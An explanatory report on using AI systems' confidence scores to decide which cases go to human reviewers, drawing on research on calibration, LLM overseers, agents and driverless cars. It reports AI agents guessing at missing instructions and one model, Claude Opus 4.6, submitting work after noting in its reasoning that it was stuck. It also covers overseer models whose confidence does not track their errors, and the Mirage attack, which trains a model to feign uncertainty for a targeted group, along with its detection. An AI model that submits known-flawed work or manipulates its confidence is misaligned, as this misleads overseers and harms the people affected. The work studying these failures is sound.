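Another approach asks reviewers to judge only parts of each case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A language model assessed all ten, and people judged only some. In its simplest version, the method picks the aspects that matter most to the final score and remain most uncertain after the model's assessment. If it used uncertainty alone, reviewers could waste time on uncertain aspects that can't change the final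 score. On about 3,400 conference papers, the method predicted the final scores about as well as full human review while using 20 to 30% of the human input.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge a confidence score by how quickly errors disappear as people take over the least confident cases. They sort cases by score, let the system keep the most confident ones, and plot the error rate among the cases it keeps against coverage. This is the risk-coverage curve. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, of which the system gets 100 wrong:

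| Coverage | Errors among unflagged cases | Error rate among unflagged cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 80% | 36 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 2% |

The first 100 reviews catch 40 errors, the next 100 catch 24, and the next 300 catch only 26. If the score were unrelated to errors, the error rate would stay near 10% at every level of coverage.

The table also shows how much the quality of review affects the workload. The 300 cases between 80% and 50% coverage have an average error rate of 8.7%. With perfect reviewers and a cut-off of 5%, the agency should review these cases too, for a total of 500. If reviewers err 8% of the time, the cut-off rises to 13%, and the agency should stop at 200 reviews.

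Real curves can be much flatter. In Chatrath and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right on 75.7% of the cases used to choose thresholds, and on 83.1% of the half where it stated the most confidence.

A score can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose every right answer gets a score of 60% and every wrong answer gets 55%. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 58% would catch every error, but the scores are wrong as probabilities. A system that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide which cases to review.

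A common measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among Chatrath and colleagues' 16 agents, AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.711 and had almost no correlation with accuracy. The agent with the highest AUROC, Qwen-3.7-Plus, had one of the lowest accuracies.

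Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, makes all of a system's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. For questions with two possible answers, it can't change which case has the higher score. The correction may not work on new cases, though. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fitted it on small samples from three tasks, and on new cases it improved the probabilities for one task and worsened them for the other two.

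An operator who applies Chow's rule directly to the scores needs good calibration, at least near the threshold. Good ranking is enough for an operator who flags a fixed share of cases or uses labeled cases to measure the error rate at each threshold.

### A fixed share or a fixed error rate

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) says an operator can either fix the coverage, meaning the share of cases the system decides itself, and minimize errors, or fix an acceptable error rate and maximize coverage. Rhode Island's rule uses a percentile threshold, which fixes the share of cases sent to people at the 10% of essays with the lowest confidence scores. An absolute threshold flags every case whose estimated chance of error exceeds a set level, however many there are.

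Suppose a state has 10,000 essays to score each year and a budget for 1,000 human reviews. In an ordinary year, 600 essays have confidence scores below 90%. The next year's question is unlike those the engine was trained on, and 3,000 essays fall below 90%. A percentile threshold that flags the 10% of essays with the lowest confidence sends 1,000 to reviewers in both years, so 2,000 essays below 90% go unreviewed in the second year. An absolute threshold of 90% flags 600 essays in the first year and 3,000 in the second. The increase alerts the state to a problem, but 3,000 reviews is three times what it budgeted for. Operators may then be tempted to lower the threshold.

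An absolute threshold gives this warning only if confidence scores fall when accuracy does. If the engine marks the unfamiliar essays badly but gives them its usual confidence scores, it will again flag about 600 essays.

The same number can also mean different things in different systems. Yorke marked an answer for hypothetical review if its score was below 0.99. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the eight GPT-4o setups, but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The score was the probability of a topic code at one selected token, and when the model wrote out its reasoning first, that token could come before the final answer. A contract that requires human review below 99% confidence therefore guarantees very little unless it also specifies how to compute the score and check it against correct answers.

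### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Selective risk control is one statistical method for choosing a threshold that meets a target error rate among unflagged cases without assuming that the scores are calibrated. Suppose the agency wants at most 5% of its unflagged decisions to be wrong. It first needs a calibration sample, a set of cases that engineers didn't use to train the software and for which people have established the right answers. The sample must include cases with high confidence scores.

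For each possible threshold, the agency counts the errors among the sample cases that would go unflagged. If it finds 35 errors in 1,000 such cases, the observed rate is 3.5%, but the true rate may be higher. A standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, gives an upper limit of about 4.6% at 95% confidence, so this threshold passes. The agency uses the passing threshold that leaves the most cases to the software.

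Strict targets require large samples. Even if the agency finds no errors, it needs a sample of at least 59 unflagged cases to support a limit of 5%, and 299 to support 1%. It also has to allow for the number of thresholds it tries, since one of a hundred might pass by luck. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes Learn-Then-Test, a method that makes this correction. If many agencies followed the corrected procedure, each with its own sample, at least 95% of them would get a threshold that meets the target.

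Conformal risk control promises something different, a limit on the average. The medical summarization paper *CARE* (2026) states the theorem behind it. To apply it, the agency counts the confident errors in a calibration sample of *n* cases and chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which

(confident errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

With a sample of 999 cases and a target of 2%, the agency can accept up to 19 confident errors. The chance that the next case will be a confident error is at most 2%, averaged over all the samples the agency might have drawn. The 2% is a share of all cases, so if 80% of cases go unflagged, it corresponds to 2.5% of those. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that an agency with an unlucky sample can have a higher error rate without contradicting the theorem, because the 2% limit applies to the average.

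Both promises require the new cases to resemble the calibration sample. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. Suppose 2% of unflagged decisions on ordinary claims are wrong, compared with 20% on claims from self-employed people. If self-employed people make 10% of the unflagged claims, the overall error rate is 3.8%, which meets the 5% target. If a recession raises their share to 30%, the overall rate rises to 7.4%, although neither the software nor the threshold has changed. Even before the recession, when the agency was meeting its target, the error rate for self-employed people was ten times the rate for other claimants.

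Salem and colleagues measured this effect with language models that answered multiple-choice questions. After the mix of easy and hard questions changed, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for different groups of questions eliminated the violations in 500 trials for two of the three models on one set of science questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Separate thresholds protect only the groups that the operator has defined and has enough labeled cases to test.

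*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* also gives a limit on how far the average rate of confident errors can rise. If no type of case or outcome has become more than 5 percentage points more common, a rate of 2% can rise to at most 7%. But the agency needs right answers for some new cases to tell how much its errors have changed. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a guarantee that depends on automated checks of the system's outputs and on conditions such as a limit on how fast the risk drifts, but doesn't require exchangeability.

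An agency that uses a guaranteed threshold therefore still has to check unflagged cases. It checked some when it built the calibration sample, and it has to check more whenever the claims or the software change.

### Two experiments from 2026

Chatrath and colleagues tested how much human review an AI agent needs to meet a given standard. The agents answered 750 questions that involved auditing hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each of the 16 agents, the researchers chose a threshold using half of the cases and tested it, unchanged, on the other half. To pass, an agent and its reviewers together had to be right on at least 76% of cases, at 95% statistical confidence.

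OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used only five different confidence scores, could pass only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to people and reached 76.2%, just above the target, but failed because the test couldn't rule out a true rate as low as 72.5%.

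No clinician reviewed the flagged cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and GPT-5.4 would have failed if the true figure were below 80.5%. Assuming the same 90%, Sonnet 5 and its reviewers together would have got 85.6% of cases right. Sonnet 5 passed comfortably, even though this result implies that about 16% of its unflagged answers, which nobody would have reviewed, were wrong.

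Li and colleagues studied a cheaper form of review, in which flagged cases go to a stronger AI model. A low-cost model called JEV picked the better of two AI-written answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 took over if JEV's confidence was below 0.9, a threshold the researchers had fixed in advance. JEV flagged 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs, and those pairs contained 85% of its errors. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. The researchers could calculate the share of errors caught because they had a right answer for every pair, including the unflagged ones. JEV was wrong on about 22 of the roughly 1,100 unflagged pairs, or 2%.

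The right threshold varied with the task. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6's accuracy, JEV needed to flag no cases in a set of ordinary comparisons, 11% in a fact-checking set, and 90% in a set of difficult problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that about 100 labeled cases from a new task could be enough to set a threshold, if the operator allowed for the small sample's uncertainty. Choosing the threshold by its average result on those cases carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. Requiring the lower confidence limit to stay within two points cut that risk to about 5%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new tasks, the more cautious method flagged 74% of them, matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and saved about a quarter of its cost.

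## Errors the system makes with confidence

Several causes of error can leave the system's confidence score high, so the errors don't trigger human review. A better score would catch some of these errors, but others would get past a threshold even if every score were perfectly calibrated.

### Why a wrong answer can score as easy

One cause is a case unlike anything in the training data. Suppose that software estimates the chance of fraud from the size of a benefit claim. Engineers trained it on claims between $1,000 and $5,000, and fraud was more common among the larger ones. It learned this formula:

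probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = (amount − 3,000) / 1,000

The formula gives 50% for a claim of $3,000 and 88% for one of $5,000. It extends this trend to give 99.99% for a claim of $12,000, although no training example was close to that size. The claim might be an honest request for a year of back payments. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved a similar result for a common type of neural network in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019). As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence approaches 100%.

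A decisive fact may also be missing from the input. For example, 1,000 claimants might give identical answers on a benefit form that doesn't ask about partners. Of these, 980 are entitled to the benefit, but the other 20 recently lost their entitlement because a partner moved in. Software that approves all 1,000 with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the 20 wrong approvals from the 980 right ones, because they all have the same score. An official who read only the form would also approve all 1,000. Human review helps here only if the reviewer can learn something the software couldn't, for instance by phoning the claimant.

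Errors in the training labels are harder to detect. Engineers often train software on past human decisions, so it learns the mistakes too. If officials had refused one in ten valid claims of a certain kind at random, the software would learn to approve such claims with about 90% confidence, which would hint at a problem. But if the officials had misread a rule and refused every one, the software would learn to refuse them with near certainty. Testing it on other past decisions wouldn't expose the fault, because its wrong refusals would match the officials' and count as correct. A calibration sample labeled by the same officials has the same weakness, so even a review threshold with a statistical guarantee could let these errors through.

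Some people design inputs to mislead the software. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a classifier labeled a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. The classifier labeled the new image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Commercial essay-scoring engines gave high marks to nonsense written by BABEL, a program built in 2014 by Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students. BABEL generates grammatical but meaningless essays from a few keywords. A fraudster who can submit many versions of a claim can find out which ones go through without review, even without knowing how the trigger works.

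Finally, training can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model trained to maximize its score will always guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading tests of language models give wrong answers and "I don't know" the same score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests for AI agents, in which a lucky guess about a missing instruction scores as well as asking.

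### An overseer that is equally confident when wrong

Some organizations use one language model to check another's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, tested five models in this role. Each overseer received a user's request for a restaurant, a list of candidates, some customer reviews and another assistant's recommendation. It then accepted or rejected the recommendation and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. In one task, the user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The flawed recommendation was a restaurant where, according to one review, two people had paid $80 for a poor meal.

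The researchers also varied how much the assistant said about checking its choice, from nothing to a long list of steps. Across 19 tasks and 4,551 judgements, the overseers almost never accepted a flawed recommendation, even when the assistant falsely claimed to have verified it. Nearly all their mistakes were rejections of correct recommendations, and more detailed accounts of the checking led three of the five models to make this mistake more often. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 96% of those with the longest one.

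Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Confidence was a better sign of error in other models. Google's Gemma-3-27B averaged 75.6 when it wrongly rejected and 91.3 when it correctly accepted, a difference of 15.7 points. The difference was 13.7 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 for MiniMax-M2.5.

A threshold of 83, about midway between Gemma's two averages, would probably send many of its wrong rejections to a person and leave most of its correct acceptances alone, although the exact numbers depend on how widely the scores vary. For Qwen, a threshold low enough to leave most correct acceptances alone would probably miss most wrong rejections too. Raising it would send similar proportions of both to reviewers, which is little better than picking cases at random. Qwen's scores were the least useful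 for deciding what to check, even though its decisions most needed checking: it wrongly rejected 294 correct recommendations, nearly two thirds of those it reviewed.

An operator who knew about this pattern could ignore the scores and have people review every rejection. In the experiment, this would have caught almost all the errors, but people would have had to review about 70% of the judgements, because half of the recommendations were deliberately flawed and the overseers rightly rejected nearly all of those. Fewer judgements would need review in a workplace where most recommendations were sound.

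### Where confidence does track errors

Confidence scores can work well when errors come from visible ambiguity. When Li and colleagues had a low-cost model compare pairs of answers, most of its errors were in the pairs flagged for low confidence. Two answers of nearly equal quality are hard to rank, and the model's probabilities can reflect that, but they can't reveal a fact that is missing from both answers.

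It is less clear that newer models have more informative scores. The two Claude Opus models in Chen and colleagues' study were less prone to wrong rejections than Qwen, and their error rates changed little with the length of the assistant's account. But the five models differed in size, developer and training, so the study can't show which difference mattered. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, more accurate agents did not generally have more informative scores.

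Training can also make a model's confidence scores less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before the final stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. Those stages included training on human feedback and were meant to make the model more useful and better behaved.

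If a system makes half as many mistakes and its scores separate right from wrong as well as before, about half as many mistakes will go unflagged. But the scores may become worse at this as accuracy improves. If better models mostly resolve cases that used to look ambiguous, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from missing facts and wrong labels, which the scores don't detect.

### When one group gets more of the confident errors

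A threshold can raise average accuracy while making matters worse for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that leaving only high-confidence cases to a classifier widened accuracy gaps between groups in five sets of images and texts. Here is an invented example with two groups of claimants:

| Group | Cases | Accuracy on all cases | Unflagged cases | Accuracy on unflagged cases |
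| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 84% | 475 | 96% |
| B | 100 | 40% | 30 | 33% |
| Both | 1,000 | 80% | 505 | 92% |

The gap between the groups has grown from 44 to 63 percentage points, and the software's decisions about group B are less accurate when it is confident than they are overall. An agency that looked only at the bottom row would still conclude that its threshold worked.

A system can make confident errors when it relies on a clue that works for most cases but misleads it in a minority. One image set contained pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the background will tend to misclassify a water bird in a forest, and it will be more confident when the forest is clearer.

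Jones and colleagues proved a more general result for classifiers that choose between two answers. For a broad family of symmetric score distributions, raising the threshold improves accuracy on a group if the classifier is right about that group more than half the time without a threshold, and reduces it if the classifier is right less than half the time. The separate thresholds for different groups that Salem and colleagues tested would therefore do little for group B. If accuracy on group B keeps falling as confidence rises, the only safe setting is to send all of that group's cases to people.

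The researchers had more success when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group. Selecting by confidence then improved accuracy for all the groups. But, like separate thresholds, this approach helps only groups that the agency has defined and has enough labeled cases for.

### Agents that don't ask

An AI agent can often resolve a missing instruction by asking its user, so its decision to ask works as a self-assessment trigger. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions, and gave them a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through,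 when a wrong assumption could already have shaped much of the work.

Trinh and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took 300 programming and database tasks and had trained annotators plant three to five gaps in each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. The gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent couldn't find or guess. A language model played the part of a knowledgeable colleague, and supplied the missing information only if a question targeted one of the gaps. An agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results for the database tasks:

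| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The best agent solved only 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information, and no agent asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps.

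The low success rates partly reflect the design, since an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four only 14% of the time. The share of gaps it asked about is a fairer measure of how often it recognizes that something is missing. By that measure, GPT-5.4 missed more than three quarters of the gaps in the database tasks.

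Many gaps show up only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An operator who scored each task's difficulty once, at the start, would probably miss most of them.

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so the option to ask made little difference to them. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A more accurate estimate of difficulty would not help in those cases, because the agent had already recognized the problem.

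People who check only the final result can miss a guess that turns out to be right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents images from a user's point of view and an ambiguous request to select an item on a website. Four models selected the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent made its choice. The agent had received an answer that settled the matter in only 3 of the 78.

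Newer models still ask infrequently. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out some of their requirements, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of attempts at these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole test, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of chatbots, deducts 4 points out of 10 if a model's questions miss the most important unknown.

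On tasks that required an action, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked the user a question in 78% of attempts when the user had explicitly said they wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. But most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation, which an agent can make without recognizing any difficulty.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that when the goal was incomplete or ambiguous, agents' success rate would rise by an average of 15.3 percentage points if they received the information they asked for. Answers would help much less where agents violated constraints on how to do the task. An agent that doesn't know a constraint exists has little reason to ask about it, which may explain part of the difference.

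Training can make a model better at asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, on 120 tasks, adding 0.3 to its reward for each question that targeted a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, it asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something general about when to ask. But the researchers could reward good questions only because they had planted the gaps and knew where they were. A company training an agent on its own past work would first have to find where someone should have asked.

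### Driverless cars and remote assistance

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can send requests for advice to remote workers when the software has low confidence about how to proceed. The workers answer, and the software continues to drive.

In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes the problem to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus then calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The filing mentions no request for remote help. If this explanation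 is right, the software acted on a wrong conclusion when it could have requested help.

The explanation may be incomplete. The safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars passing the bus without visibly stopping or even slowing down first.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The filing, which covers 3,791 vehicles, doesn't mention a request for help either. Like Claude Opus 4.6 when it submitted work after recognizing that it was stuck, the car detected a problem but didn't respond adequately.

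In another incident, the car did request human help, but the answer was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of January 12, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while students were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

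In that case the trigger worked but the review failed. Seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, later assured a US senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. But a car requests human help to check whether a bus's signals are active because its software hasn't determined this itself, so it is poorly placed to detect a wrong answer.

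The Austin incident happened after Waymo had updated the software in every affected car. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the problem. Waymo had reported completing the update in November 2025, but according to NHTSA, more than half of the incidents came later.

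Programming cars to ask for help more often can overload remote staff who keep up on an ordinary day, if one event makes many cars uncertain at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic signals in one day. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the blackout caused a surge in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting for answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

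All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their vehicles receive remote help. Even that figure would omit cases where a car should have requested help and didn't. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded the cars that failed to stop, whether or not those cars had requested help.

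## How incentives and selected queues weaken review

Even an accurate confidence score doesn't guarantee good review. The operator pays for each case it reviews, so it has a reason to review fewer. Applicants can learn what gets a case through quickly. Reviewers' judgments also depend on what the software shows them and which other cases they see.

### Thresholds that follow the staff

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 errors, the 100 least confident cases contained 40 errors and the next 100 contained 24. Suppose that an agency reviews 200 cases, then halves its queue to save money. If reviewers are always right, the results are:

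| Reviews | Cost at $20 each | Errors caught | Errors missed | Errors caught per 100 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | $4,000 | 64 | 36 | 32 |
| 100 | $2,000 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The agency saves $2,000 and lets through 24 more errors, which cost $9,600 at $400 each. It may still save money overall if claimants bear most of that cost. If only $50 of each $400 falls on the agency, its own losses rise by $1,200, less than it saves. If it applied Chow's rule to its own costs alone, it would review only cases with more than a 40% chance of error, instead of 5%. The cut also looks like a success in the last column, because reviewers now find more errors per 100 cases.

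Something similar happened at U.S. Bank, which used software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. Like a self-assessment trigger, the software controlled what investigators saw, though it did not estimate its own reliability. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network reported in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank capped the alerts from the six queries that generated the most. The bank had about 30 investigators, and an employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

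The bank had evidence that the caps were much too tight and kept reportable cases out of the review queue. Staff regularly checked samples of transactions that fell just short of the alert limits, and in November 2011 they concluded that, on average, half of these had led to a suspicious activity report over the past year. The bank kept the caps and stopped the checks in April 2012. A later review, mostly of six-month periods, led it to file 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

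After the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed to automatically remove violent images in content from Israel and Gaza. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, explains that this made Meta less likely to miss prohibited posts where human reviewers were scarce, but more likely to remove permitted ones. That November, the software removed a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a Gaza hospital. The user appealed, and Meta automatically rejected the appeal because the software had high confidence that the post broke the rules. After the Board took up the case, Meta called the post "borderline" and restored it.

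UK police use facial recognition software that compares a picture of a suspect with about 19 million custody photographs and shows officers the possible matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a September 2024 review found that the software produced more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police chiefs increased the confidence required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

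The Home Office reports about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would cut the number of searches that produce a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The police and U.S. Bank each chose the setting that suited their own work, although the police wanted more cases sent to people and the bank wanted fewer. Much of the harm from a wrong match falls on the person it identifies.

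### Uncertainty on purpose

If flagged cases take longer, an operator may also want to flag particular people. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a certain group of borrowers but fears a discrimination claim if it rejects them. It could make its software report low confidence in their applications, then put them through a slow review with repeated demands for documents. Many would give up, and the lender's records would show few rejections.

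Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed how to do this with an attack they call Mirage. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the right answer as much probability as possible. Mirage does the same for most applicants, but for the chosen group it trains the model towards a more even split that still favors the right answer. With *C* possible answers and a setting *ε* between 0 and 1, the target probabilities are:

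right answer: *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*

each wrong answer: (1 − *ε*)/*C*

With two possible answers and *ε* = 0.2, the right answer gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still chooses correctly, but a threshold of 87% would flag every such case.

In one test, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The researchers targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. This group made up about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy on the group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it. Its overall accuracy also barely changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

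Checking calibration exposes the attack, because the model is right about 94% of the time on people to whom it assigns a confidence of around 60%. An auditor can group cases with known answers into bands by confidence score, then compare each band's average score with its accuracy. In the loan test, the gap in the affected band was about 11 percentage points. This is less than the 34-point difference between 60% and 94%, probably because the band also contained borrowers about whom the model was genuinely uncertain.

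A lender may refuse to disclose its model, and a dishonest one could invent the scores it reports. Confidential Guardian, the researchers' proposed check, addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a model, which fixes it without disclosing it. The lender then proves that this model produced the scores for the auditor's cases, that each score is in the right band, and that the gap in every band is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or 7 minutes for 1,000 cases. For a large image model, it took an estimated 333 seconds per case, or about 93 hours for 1,000.

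The check works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. Failing it doesn't prove bad intent, since models can also be badly calibrated by accident. A lender could also pass with honest scores and then treat some flagged applicants worse than others. A regulator would need to compare waiting times and outcomes among flagged cases to detect this. Rabanser and colleagues demonstrated the attack on research data and do not report that any lender has used it.

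The same check could help find confident errors. It measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in both directions, so it would also reveal overconfidence if the auditor has enough high-scoring cases with known answers.

### Applicants who learn what looks routine

If a flag means delay or closer scrutiny, applicants have a reason to avoid one. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay under the limit. A confidence threshold is harder to see than a dollar amount, but response times can reveal it. Suppose a benefits agency's software approves unflagged claims within minutes, while flagged claims take three weeks. An adviser who files hundreds of claims a year can work out which descriptions of a job or an illness get immediate approval, and clients may then use those descriptions whether or not they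 are accurate.

People who don't think of themselves as cheating may do this too. Someone with a regular wage and a little income from repairing bicycles may hear that mentioning the repairs delays payment. If they leave the repairs out, the claim looks routine and lacks the fact a reviewer would have needed.

Simple gaps in a trigger are even easier to exploit. After an account at U.S. Bank set off an alert, the bank's system suppressed new alerts from the same queries for 90 days, however suspicious the activity looked. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. FinCEN does not suggest that customers knew about the rule, but a customer who did could have exploited it.

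It is hard to measure how often applicants game a trigger, because a successful attempt looks like an ordinary case. An agency could hide the trigger by delaying routine approvals as long as reviewed ones, but it would lose much of the speed that led it to automate.

### Missing prompts and wrong suggestions

Much of the evidence on how software affects reviewers comes from mammography, where computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a specialist to examine. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 specialists the mammograms of 60 women with the software's marks, and showed another 19 specialists the same mammograms without the marks. Half of the women had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed.

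Six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Among the others, when the software had put no marks on a mammogram with cancer, specialists who used it made the right decision 33% of the time, and those without it 54%. When it had marked only the wrong areas, the figures were 55% and 67%. The researchers could not assign specialists to the two groups at random, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

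The specialists who used the software knew it from an earlier trial, in which it marked most healthy cases as well as most cancers. They may therefore have found the absence of marks more informative than their presence. In the new set, the software left 8 of the 30 cancers and about 8 of the 30 healthy cases unmarked, so an unmarked mammogram was no more likely to be healthy than any other. Some specialists may have searched unmarked images less carefully, and others may have dismissed something suspicious because the software hadn't marked it. *The message matters*, a later study of mammogram reading, cites several experiments with the same pattern: correct marks reduce misses, but people miss more cancers when the software fails than when they have no software.

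Wrong suggestions can also mislead people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers chose it 63% of the time with or without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

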